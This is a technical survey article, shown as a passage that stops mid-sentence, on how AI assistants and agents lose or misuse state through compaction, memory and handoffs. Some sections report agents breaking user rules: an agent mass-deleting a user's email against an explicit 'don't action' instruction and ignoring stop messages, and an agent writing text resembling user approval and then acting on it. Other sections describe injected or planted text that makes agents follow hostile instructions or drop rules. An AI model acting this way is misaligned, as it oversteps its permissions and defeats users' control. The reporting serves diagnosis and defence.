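# Memory and state failures in AI assistants, tool-using agents, pipelines and multi-agent systems

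## Where AI systems keep their state

An AI system's *state* is everything it carries from one step of its work to the next that can change what it does, such as the text of a conversation, a saved preference, a file on disk, or an instruction like "ask before deleting". Memory and state failures are errors that result from how the system carries this information. The system may lose a fact, keep using a value after someone has replaced it, or hold two copies of a record that disagree. These failures occur in chat assistants, agents that operate software, and groups of agents that divide a job.

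Each of these systems runs on a large language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. The model keeps nothing between one call and the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation with every request. The developer can even write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no record to check them against. If a user writes that the monthly purchase limit has dropped from $500 to $300, the assistant can follow the new limit only while that sentence, or something derived from it, is in the text it receives.

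Some services store the conversation for the developer, but the model still processes all of it on each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, part of the documentation for the GPT models, describes how a program can send the identifier of the previous response instead of the whole exchange. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) as new input each time. Stored history can also expire. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, while Anthropic's message threads, a trial feature, expire five minutes after the last request.

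There is also a limit on the number of tokens in a single request, called the *context window*. OpenAI counts the model's output and intermediate reasoning toward this limit, as well as the input. Several current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. A long job can fill even a window that large, and code then has to determine what to leave out.

That code is part of the *harness*, the software around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for everything that executes between model calls. The harness assembles the model's input, runs its tools, shortens its history, and reads and writes its memory. In one comparison the paper cites, coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to a factor of 40 in the tokens they used per solved task. When a user complains that "the model forgot", the cause may be in harness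 code that ran before the model received its input.

### Four stores and eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state into four stores. The *working context* is what the model can currently read: instructions, rule files, tool descriptions, retrieved memories, a summary of older turns, and recent results. They also include the key-value cache (KV cache) here, which holds intermediate calculations that a server keeps to avoid processing the same text twice. *Session history* is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. *Persistent memory* holds records that outlast the run. The *outside environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages, or the windows of a desktop application.

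People often confuse session history with working context, and so misdiagnose many failures. A rule that appears in the transcript may have been missing from the model's context when the model broke it. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering account of a hosted service for long-running agents, makes this distinction in a heading, "The session is not Claude's context window". The harness can recover messages it has removed from the context only if it stored them elsewhere. The service therefore writes every event to a log outside the harness, so that after a crash a new harness can read the log and resume. In an earlier design, the log, the harness and the agent's files shared one container, and the session was lost when that container failed.

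Persistent memory changes what a designer has to worry about. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, contrast it with the usual arrangement, in which an agent finishes a task and resets. For an agent that resets, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are most of what there is to check. An agent with persistent state can act on a permission or a summary that dates from months ago, and filtering today's prompt will not remove it. (Their survey of 435 works found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it.)

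State moves between the stores through eight kinds of transfer, and most of them are visible in products that people use now.

*Context assembly* comes first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness of Claude Code, a coding agent, loads the project's instruction file, automatic memory notes, tool names and skill descriptions before the user types anything. An *observation* then adds something from the environment to the context, such as a web page or the output of a command. An *action* changes the environment, for example by editing a file or placing an order.

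*Compaction* replaces older parts of the context with a summary or a placeholder so that work can continue. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary, then re-reads up to five recently modified files. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. It reloads the main instruction file in full, but not rules that entered the context only because the agent opened a matching file, so the summary has to include those rules. The file that contains a *standing rule*, an instruction meant to hold for the rest of the work, can therefore determine whether the rule survives compaction.

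A *memory write* saves something for later runs. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the company's hosted service, where each session starts with a fresh context and a memory store appears to the agent as a directory of text documents. The developer attaches the store as read-only or read-write, and several sessions can share it. *Consolidation* merges and rewrites what earlier runs saved. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a background job that reads a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced by the latest value. The original store is unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one.

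*Rollback* returns the system to an earlier saved state. In principle, it has to cover all four stores and the server's cache. *Delegation* passes a task and part of the state to another agent with its own working context. When a Claude Code subagent finishes, it returns only a summary and a little metadata. The files it read remain in its own context window, so the delegating agent cannot check the summary against them without reading the files itself.

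Shah and Kathrotia keep the harness's record of active approvals and past transfers separate from the four stores. An agent can modify its environment and its memory, and a rollback truncates the session history, so this record has to be stored where the agent cannot modify it. They also attach an audit record to every transfer.

### Three ways a transfer fails

A transfer can admit unchecked content. Web pages and tool results contain text that the model may treat as instructions. On InjecAgent, a 2024 test, an agent followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases, though that rate is too old to describe current models. The problem lasts longer when the harness stores such text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. An agent can also make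 this kind of unchecked write without an attacker, by saving its own wrong guess as a fact.

A transfer can also lose content by rewriting it. On ConPACT, a set of tests for compaction, summarisers kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them preserved most of them. In another experiment, on real software repairs, agents whose old tool results were replaced with placeholders solved as many problems as agents working from summaries, at lower cost. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss of constraints. This is plausible, but the repair experiment supports it only indirectly because it counted solved problems, not surviving constraints.

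Consolidation can also lose information in a less obvious way, by keeping a claim but dropping its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who wrote it, or the limits its source placed on its use. A supplier's remark about the budget is then stored as if the finance department had made it. Shah and Kathrotia found this problem, which they call authority collapse, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

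A transfer can also restore state incompletely. Claude Code's rewind command lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both, but according to Anthropic it does not undo file changes made by shell commands or edits made by most subagents. After a rewind, a change may remain on disk with no record of it in the conversation.

The KV cache, an exception to the rule that a model keeps nothing between calls, can cause another version of this failure. In 25 of 63 audited cases, cached calculations from an abandoned branch of work changed a protected decision, even though the request did not contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's cache after an abort, and not on servers that reuse a cache only when the text matches exactly. Investigators working on a vulnerable server therefore can't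 rely on the request text alone to show what influenced the model.

One failed transfer can cause another. For example, a very large observation can fill the context and trigger compaction early, the summary can garble a rule, and a memory write can then store the garbled version as fact. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue that such errors persist and accumulate in memory that an agent keeps revising, whereas an error in a fixed reference store spoils one lookup. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments have so far covered only parts of the chain. Shah and Kathrotia know of no single benchmark that runs from injected text through lossy compaction to an incomplete rollback.

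When diagnosing a failure, checking the transfers in their scheme is not enough. Every transfer can succeed and the system can still act wrongly, because the model uses an old value even though the current one is in its context. Acting on an outdated or incomplete version in this way is called *state drift*, and better storage does not fix it.

### Four arrangements, by who can write what

Systems with very different architectures have the same stores and transfers. For finding a fault, the main difference between these architectures is which agents can write to which store. In all of them, the harness writes the session history.

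| Arrangement | Working context | Persistent memory | Outside environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single assistant | One, which user and assistant fill by talking | The assistant writes, if it has a store | The assistant cannot change it |
| Tool-using agent | One, which tool results also fill | The agent writes | The agent writes |
| Pipeline | One per agent, starting from the previous agent's output | Agents write in turn | Agents write in turn |
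| Concurrent agents, up to a swarm | One per agent, which messages and shared records also fill | Several agents write at once | Several agents write at once |

A *single assistant* converses and may save notes, but it changes nothing else outside the conversation. A *tool-using agent* can act outside the conversation, so acting on a wrong belief can cost money or delete files. Its beliefs can also become outdated, because the environment may change after the agent checks it.

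In a *pipeline*, agents work in a fixed order, and each passes its work to the next in a *handoff* of text or files. A later agent may see nothing of the earlier work except this handoff. Anything the handoff leaves out is missing for every later agent, unless one of them goes back to the source.

*Concurrent agents* work at the same time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, treat memory among several agents as a matter of routing, separate from the basic operations of a single agent's memory. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems that serve several users, distinguishes the main options. Only its author can read a private memory; every agent can read and write a shared one; a hybrid gives each agent both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the hybrid case as a formula:

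$$\text{context}_i(t) = R(M_i, q_i) \cup R(M_{\text{shared}}, q_i)$$

Each agent works from what a single query retrieves from both its private store and the shared store. Through the shared store, one agent can pick up another's findings or mistakes without any messages passing between them.

Agents can also share state without a memory store. Under Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, all the agents in a session use the same files and credentials, but each keeps its own conversation history. One agent can therefore change a file while another still has the old text in its context, even though neither made a faulty transfer. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) compares this to processors that share memory, where formal rules determine when and in what order each processor's writes become visible to the others. It found no equivalent rules for agents.

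A *swarm* is a large group of agents working at once with little or no central direction, but *SwarmBench* (2026) uses "agent swarm" for a hierarchy in which a single orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents as it goes and combines their results. A person inspecting such a hierarchy can start at the orchestrator, where all the reports arrive, whereas a swarm without central direction has no such place.

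Real products mix these arrangements. On Anthropic's service, an agent can write a program that runs other agents in phases. The phases run one after another, as in a pipeline, and the agents within a phase can work at the same time.

### One purchase limit, five failures

Each of these arrangements can mishandle the purchase limit, which was lowered from $500 to $300 a month. A single assistant still quotes $500 when the user asks how much is left to spend. A tool-using agent loses the rule partway through a long job and buys equipment for $450. In a pipeline, an early agent passes the limit on as advice, and the agent that places the order does not treat it as binding. Two concurrent agents each see the same $300 available, and each spends $200. In a swarm, one agent writes a false note that the limit no longer applies, and the others copy it.

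## Finding out why a single assistant forgets or remembers wrongly

Suppose the user with the $300 purchase limit has spent $120 this month and asks how much is left. The assistant answers $380, which would be right if the limit were still $500. It may never have saved the new limit, or it may have saved it and failed to find it. The model may have read both limits and picked the old one, or read only the new one and made a mistake with it. The user can't tell which of these happened, and fixing the wrong stage won't correct the error.

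An investigator can separate them by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first "no":

1. Did the system store the fact, including the details that matter?
2. Did it retrieve the fact for this request?
3. Did the model choose the current version?
4. Did the model use that version correctly?

The order matters because nobody can judge how a model used a fact it never received. The memory store answers the first question, and the exact text that the harness sent to the model answers the second. For an assistant without a memory store, both come down to whether the sentence was still in the context, since compaction may have removed it. The last two questions require comparing the answer with that text. (If a stored fact was false from the start, for instance because an attacker planted it, all four answers can be "yes".)

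*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory errors into four categories that are similar to the questions but do not match them one to one. It also introduces a benchmark to tell the categories apart.

| Question | What to inspect | Category in MemFail |
|---|---|---|
| Stored? | The memory store | Storage failure if there is no trace of the fact; summary failure if a key detail is gone |
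| Retrieved? | The model's exact input | Retrieval failure |
| Current version chosen? | Old and new values, with dates | Storage failure if the system never replaced the old value; reasoning failure if the model had both and picked the old one |
| Used correctly? | The answer | Reasoning failure |

The third question has no category of its own, and none of the benchmark's five datasets includes a newer fact that replaces an older one, so the benchmark is mainly useful for the first two questions.

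### Failures of storage and retrieval

Garg and colleagues tested four open-source memory systems. Mem0 extracts short facts and has a model decide whether to add, update or delete entries. A-MEM writes longer, linked notes, StructMem builds a graph of entities and their relations, and SimpleMem keeps a flat list of entries. For comparison, they tested a system that saves each conversation whole without summarising it.

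Each dataset tests a particular stage. *Conditional-Facts* contains conditional rules. In one example, a man draws maps only after a negotiation, and the question is whether he would draw one after meditating. A harder version spreads the rule over three separate sentences. *Coexisting-Facts* gives two to five compatible preferences, such as three kinds of hat, followed by a question that needs all of them. A system that treats each new preference as a correction will lose the earlier ones. *Persona-Retrieval* supplies a long profile of one person, then mixes in questions about somebody else, to which the right answer is "I don't know". *Long-Hop* stores the links of a chain in separate conversations, and the question is where the chain ends.

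After each answer, a judge model inspects the whole store and the retrieved entries. It checks in turn whether the store contains any trace of the fact (storage), whether the critical detail survived (summary), whether the search returned the entry (retrieval), and whether the answering model used it (reasoning). When people graded 100 examples by hand, the judge's error types matched theirs 98.4% of the time. Every disagreement was between storage and summary or between summary and retrieval. The sample contained no reasoning errors, so this comparison didn't test how well the judge identifies them.

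No system did best on every task. StructMem did well on chains and conditions but very poorly on coexisting preferences, while Mem0 showed the opposite pattern. Mem0 was also the only system with many storage failures, because its model made too few write calls to save every detail of a long profile. The other three usually stored some trace of a fact, then lost the important part in the summary or failed to retrieve it. A-MEM's long notes reduced summary errors, but they used many more tokens and did not help on tasks that depend on retrieval.

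All four systems compressed the harder conditional facts too much. In one case, a man builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory kept the hobby and a "motivation chart" but lost the threshold. When the question put his motivation at 5 out of 10, the model hedged instead of answering no.

Retrieving more entries helped where retrieval was the weak stage, but did little once a summary had dropped the detail. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, because the model wrote long memories that cluttered the context. Garg and colleagues tried models such as Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, so the flagship models of late 2026 might do better. The system that saved whole conversations could not make summary errors, and it did relatively well on conditions. It did worst on chains and coexisting preferences,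 where the search has to find facts from several conversations.

Retrieval can also fail because of how the user asks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question across several messages changes what a search returns, even when the content is the same. Adding the user's earlier messages to the search query improved results for six of seven retrieval methods. So it is worth reading the query the harness sent before rebuilding a memory store.

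### Choosing the current version

An assistant can pass the first two questions and fail the third. In one case from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, the user revises a price several times and Gemini 3.1 Pro reports an outdated one. The model's own earlier replies still contain the old values, which compete with the update. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes the same problem with saved memories, where an agent acts on a stored "usual airline" after the user has switched, even though the current context has the right answer.

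Both are examples of state drift. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift on LongMemEval, a test of long-term chat memory, in a version that supplies all the evidence for each question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed 36 of 306 questions. Two judge models from different families both labelled 16 of those failures as drift, after ruling out other explanations such as a correct answer in the wrong format.

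The true number may be lower. Two human annotators reviewed 12 failures from several benchmarks, many of which the judges had disputed. One annotator found drift in one case and the other in three, while the judge model had labelled six as drift. Where the judge model had labelled drift, the annotators often found a formatting error or no error. Fan and colleagues argue that requiring two judges to agree already corrects for much of this, but they still treat the model-labelled rates as upper bounds.

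One of the 16 cases shows that a diagnosis can be debatable. A user mentions a 1-gallon fish tank once in passing, then a 5-gallon tank, and later discusses a new 20-gallon tank at length. The user asks how many tanks there are, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", which is the 1-gallon tank. The model answers two instead of three. Fan and colleagues attribute the error to the small tank's single mention, but it could also be a miscount. In a separate comparison, the same model answered three with its reasoning mode off and two with it on, so an investigator should ask a question several times before diagnosing the error.

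The judges agreed fairly well on whether a failure was drift, but hardly at all on why the system had used the wrong value. Fan and colleagues therefore built StateMemBench, where they set the cause in advance. It has 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance. Of these, 190 are short, with a median of 165 turns, and 44 are long, with a median of 599. A program replays every change in a scenario to compute the right answer. It also applies deliberately flawed rules, such as "trust the value mentioned most often", to compute the answer a system would give if it failed in that way.

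For the purchase limit, the right answer is $180 and the careless one is $380. The grader counts the careless answer separately from all other wrong answers, so a system that drifts gets a different result from one that is simply lost. The scenarios cover five types of error:

- **Status:** a value has changed, but the assistant still gives the old one, such as the $500 limit.
- **Salience:** nothing has changed, but a value that came up more often wins. The user has discussed a $500 travel budget all week, and the assistant applies it to equipment.
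- **Sequence:** the assistant has the new limit but repeats the $380 it worked out under the old one.
- **Compound:** several of these mechanisms interact.
- **Anti-trap:** the earlier value is still right, and the assistant wrongly discards it, perhaps because the user mentioned another team's limit.

Scores were low. With the full history in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the drift answer to 64%. A low drift rate can be misleading. A memory system called LightMem drifted on only 15%, but it gave a recognisable answer to just 52 of the 322 questions. Searching the history instead of reading all of it can also cause problems. *MemOps* (2026), which tests how assistants remember, update and forget, found that long contexts and retrieval of single turns both made it harder for models to follow a series of changes.

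### Marking what a change makes obsolete

Fan and colleagues also built StateMem, a memory system that records which facts depend on which. With the purchase limit, it would work like this:

1. After each turn, a model call splits the message into short records: "limit is $500", "$120 spent", "$380 left". Each record has an identifier, a priority, a source, and links to the records it depends on. The $380 record links to the other two.
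2. When the user lowers the limit, the model marks the $500 record as superseded and adds a $300 record. The old record stays in the store for auditing, but the answering model no longer sees it.
3. Ordinary code follows the links, without any model call, and flags each record that depends on the changed one. This flags the $380.
4. When the user asks a question, the model receives the active records, the reason for each flag, and an instruction to recompute. It subtracts $120 from $300 and answers $180.

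StateMem scored 0.363 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best alternative scored 0.205. StateMem still got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong. Each score comes from a single run, and StateMem's design mirrors the careless rules behind the test, so Fan and colleagues regard the margin as an upper bound.

Most of the gain came from marking superseded records, which raised the score from 0.174 to 0.298. The dependency check did not help overall, and StateMem scored 0.373 without it. The check helped slightly in short conversations but hurt in long ones, where it flagged values that were still correct. A developer with limited time should probably start with step 2.

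A simpler repair worked much better when the conversation fitted in the context. Before answering, the model writes out the history of each relevant value, with turn numbers, and then applies fixed rules, such as replacing earlier values with later ones and recalculating derived numbers instead of quoting them. On 60 scenarios, six memory and retrieval systems running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 68% and 75% with this method. They scored between 43% and 57% with a control prompt that asked for relevant information but left out the value histories and the rules.

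StateMemBench states every dependency explicitly, which real users rarely do. If a user mentions starting a job in another city, the commute in the assistant's memory is probably out of date, even though nobody has said so. A system that does well on StateMemBench may still miss such unstated changes, which *STALE* (2026) tests for.

### When old entries are worse than no memory

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm outdated memory entries can do. In their main test, an agent chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tool worked. Partway through, the right tool changes without warning. While this change was in effect, an agent with an *append-only* memory, which keeps every entry available, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. An agent using TEPA, their system for retiring entries that new evidence contradicts,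 succeeded on 95.0%. A second test with real files gave nearly the same results.

Without a memory, the agent falls back on its ordinary choice, which is sometimes right. An append-only memory instead supplies a specific and outdated answer. Ranking entries by relevance does not help, because the old entry is about exactly the right subject. Zhou and colleagues express the condition for harm as

$$\xi\eta > b$$

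where $\xi$ is the probability that the search returns the old value, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If the old value comes up 80% of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the memory has to improve success by 40 percentage points elsewhere just to break even.

Overwriting old entries also failed, again scoring 0.210. This memory saved only successful choices. After the change, the agent kept trying the old tool and failing, so it never saved a new choice to replace the old entry.

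TEPA also learns from failures. It files each entry under a key, such as the tool for a certain kind of file, and counts the observations that support it ($s$) and contradict it ($f$). From these it estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

TEPA retires an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when its recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The second rule is important for well-established entries because one with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradictions before $q$ fell below 0.3. Retired entries go to an archive, where a person can inspect them. Most of the remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before enough contradictions had built up.

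These tests used a fixed program to choose the actions, ready-made keys and no language model, so the 0.950 shows that the bookkeeping works but not how a real assistant would behave. Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a separate test, with questions about facts that the input updates directly. Append-only memory scored 0.583, while TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 0.890. Overwriting is therefore enough when the user states the new value and the system can tell which entry it replaces. On questions that required linking several facts, TEPA scored only 0.040.

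In a test of changing user preferences, append-only memory scored 0.138 when the preferences reversed, against 0.837 for no memory. A version of TEPA that tries out entries before relying on them avoided this collapse by retiring old preferences, but over the whole test it did no better than having no memory. This suggests turning the memory off and asking again as a simple diagnostic test. If the answer improves, outdated entries are a likely cause.

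### Using the fact when instructions arrive over many turns

A model can have the right version and still not apply it. In another case from *Hy-MultiTurn*, Grok 4.5 recalls that the user has a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, yet recommends other flowers that are toxic to cats. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found that a model can recall an instruction when asked and still break it later in the conversation. Asking the assistant "what is my limit?" therefore tests only recall, and an assistant that answers correctly may still break the limit. Most models in that work were stable over 12 turns, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.0 at turn 3 to 54.0 at turn 12.

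Researchers have studied this problem most closely with instructions that arrive in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models a complete instruction in one message with spreading it over several. Spreading it out lowered models' best-case performance by 15% and raised their unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, by 112%. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then stuck to the guess.

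Newer models still have this problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested recent models and found the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found losses in all five models they tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, GPT-5.6 Luna still lost 5.4 points even when it was given documents to search.

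There is less evidence for the newest models. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools in conversation, Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The conversation itself may not have caused this drop, because the judge had no access to tool results from earlier requests. None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026, so we don't know how much their performance drops over a conversation.

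Some of the loss occurs because the model's own earlier replies distract it, even though the instructions are still there. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that performance partly recovered when the harness removed those replies and kept the user's messages. Li and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped with function calls and hurt with code, where the model presumably needs to see what it has already written.

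Removing every reply is therefore a poor general repair but a useful test. If the answer becomes right without the earlier replies, one of them probably caused the error. The investigator should also rerun the unedited conversation, because the result can change by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

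*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation: the model misunderstands what the user means. Its proposed repair is a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which reduced the loss. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that misreads an early message will also write a misleading reply. The repair that Laban's team recommends addresses both. The user asks the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starts a new conversation from the summary. (The user should check it first, since a summary can drop a condition.)

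Training can also close much of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) to answer a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one. The models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance.

### Finding the repair that gains most

Suppose an investigator has gone through many of an assistant's answers and estimated a success rate for each question: 0.95 for storing the fact, 0.90 for retrieving it, 0.85 for choosing the current version and 0.95 for using it. Each rate counts only the cases that passed the earlier stages. The overall success rate is their product:

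$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.69$$

| Stage | Success rate | Failures per 1,000 requests | Overall rate if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 0.95 | 50 | 0.73 |
| Retrieving | 0.90 | 95 | 0.77 |
| Choosing the version | 0.85 | 128 | 0.81 |
| Using | 0.95 | 36 | 0.73 |

Perfectly repairing the third stage would help most, raising the overall rate from 0.69 to 0.81. But an improvement of five percentage points at any single stage adds about four points overall, so an easy improvement to retrieval may be the better first step. The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes that the rescued cases do as well in later stages as the others.

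A model can answer correctly without retrieving the right memory, which can distort the estimates. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the question was what colour blood is in air, and the search returned a memory about fortune cookies. The model still answered correctly from general knowledge. Test questions should therefore use facts the model could not guess, such as an unusual purchase limit.

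The investigator can also estimate the rates without classifying every failure, by supplying the right fact by hand at different points and running the same questions again:

1. Put only the current fact in the model's input. Now only the last stage can fail, and the expected success rate is 0.95.
2. Put both the old and the current values in the input, with their dates. The model also has to choose, and the rate falls to 0.81.
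3. Write a correct record into the store beside the old one, and let retrieval run normally. The rate falls to 0.73.
4. Run the unchanged system, which also has to store the fact. The rate is 0.69.

Each test adds one stage, so the drop from one test to the next shows how much that stage lowers the score. The largest drop here, from 0.95 to 0.81, comes from choosing the version. LongMemEval with all the evidence supplied uses the same principle, since it removes storage and retrieval from the test.

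The supplied fact should appear where the harness normally puts memories, in the same format. A reminder in the user's latest message is easier for the model to follow, so it could hide a fault in the stages after retrieval and make storage or retrieval look like the cause.

The same tests can diagnose a single failure if the investigator runs each one several times. If the assistant reliably answers $180 when its input contains only the $300 limit, and goes back to $380 when the old limit is added, the fault is in how it chooses between the two limits, so a better search will not fix it.

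## Keeping a tool-using agent's rules and its picture of the world intact

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told the agent, "don't action until I tell you to". She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can operate their accounts. It began deleting emails in bulk anyway. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and killed the program.

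Yue blamed compaction in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her condition. She had given the condition only in the chat, according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware).

Her explanation is plausible, but the public evidence for it is thin. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) rests on a single news report of her account. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her condition, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, but her question repeated the condition, so the answer is weak evidence of what was in the context during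 the deletions.

The later messages probably failed because the harness didn't recognize them as stop commands, which compaction doesn't explain either. Yue's screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the deletions were under way. Before OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words, such as "stop" or "abort". None of Yue's messages matched. The change added two of her three phrases, and OpenClaw (2026) added the third in a release within days, which suggests that her case prompted the change.

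The harness treats any other message as ordinary conversation, which may reach the model too late. OpenClaw's current documentation describes one mode that delivers new messages during a run, but only after any running tool has finished, and another that holds them until the run ends. One command in Yue's screenshot was written to loop until it had cleared everything old, and a loop like that can delete a lot of email before the model reads a new message.

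The incident therefore probably involved two separate faults, and a better summary would have fixed only one of them. It also shows that an agent with tools may act before anyone sees that the rule is gone, and that its record of its actions can then differ from what happened.

### How compaction loses a rule

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure:

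1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction at a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window.
2. It asks a model to summarise the work so far. In OpenCode, the open-source coding harness they used, the prompt asks what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and which constraints should persist.
3. It starts a new context containing the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), the summary, and an instruction to continue.
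4. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the first summary together with the newer work. A rule that the first summary omitted will stay lost unless someone restates it.

A rule like Yue's is easy to leave out of a summary because it is one sentence near the start of a long history, and the agent can carry on with the task without it. The summary is also very short. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals. They were hardly longer than summaries of 10,000-token histories, so in a long session many more details have to fit into the same few hundred tokens. On one set of tool-using sessions, the share of rules that survived reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew.

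Wang and colleagues also restaged Yue's request. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context at 100,000. They ran the agent up to that point 20 times, then continued each run separately with five different messages, such as "Keep going", for 100 continuations in total.

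The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the condition (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because there were only 20 different summaries.

Restating the condition right after compaction reduced the deletions to 13 in 100. In one of the remaining cases, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. A missing rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but an agent can also break a rule that is in its context.

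The 17% average for rule survival on ConPACT comes from Wang and colleagues, who built the benchmark. (Salle and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work as CompInt.) The results behind that average varied widely. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the rules, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. The hardest histories were artificial, since each joined about 128 separate chats on similar topics. The average therefore reflects a particular mix of methods and histories and should not be used to predict what a given product will keep.

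Rules that people had written into real software issues did not do much better, with no method preserving more than 28.6%.

Users can make a rule more likely to survive compaction by changing how they state it. In tool-using sessions with the best open-model summariser, calling a rule "important" raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. Position mattered more, with a survival rate of 36% for a rule in the first message and 80% for one in the last message before compaction. Repeating a rule also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. None of these methods is reliable enough for a rule that protects someone's data.

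### What agents do once the rule is gone

A lost rule does no harm if the agent never has a reason to break it, so Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, built sessions that give it one. An early message sets a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills the context, and finally the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran seven models on nine tasks under seven conditions, three times each, for 1,323 episodes.

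With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 in none. When no rule had been stated, the overall rate was 47%, so compaction removed almost two-thirds of the rules' effect.

The result depended heavily on whether the summary kept the rule. Chen checked this for five of the models. When the rule survived, they broke it in 0 of 90 episodes. When the summary dropped it, they broke it in 38% of 315. (These episodes include some with planted text meant to crowd out the rule or make the summariser omit it. An outsider who can get text into the agent's context can cause this failure deliberately.)

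Summaries that drop rules may also be worse in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1. The model committed violations in 60% of episodes when the summary lacked the rule, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. An investigator can test a real failure the same way, by restoring the rule and rerunning the agent from that point several times with its tools disconnected from real accounts.

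In another experiment, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 episodes per cell.

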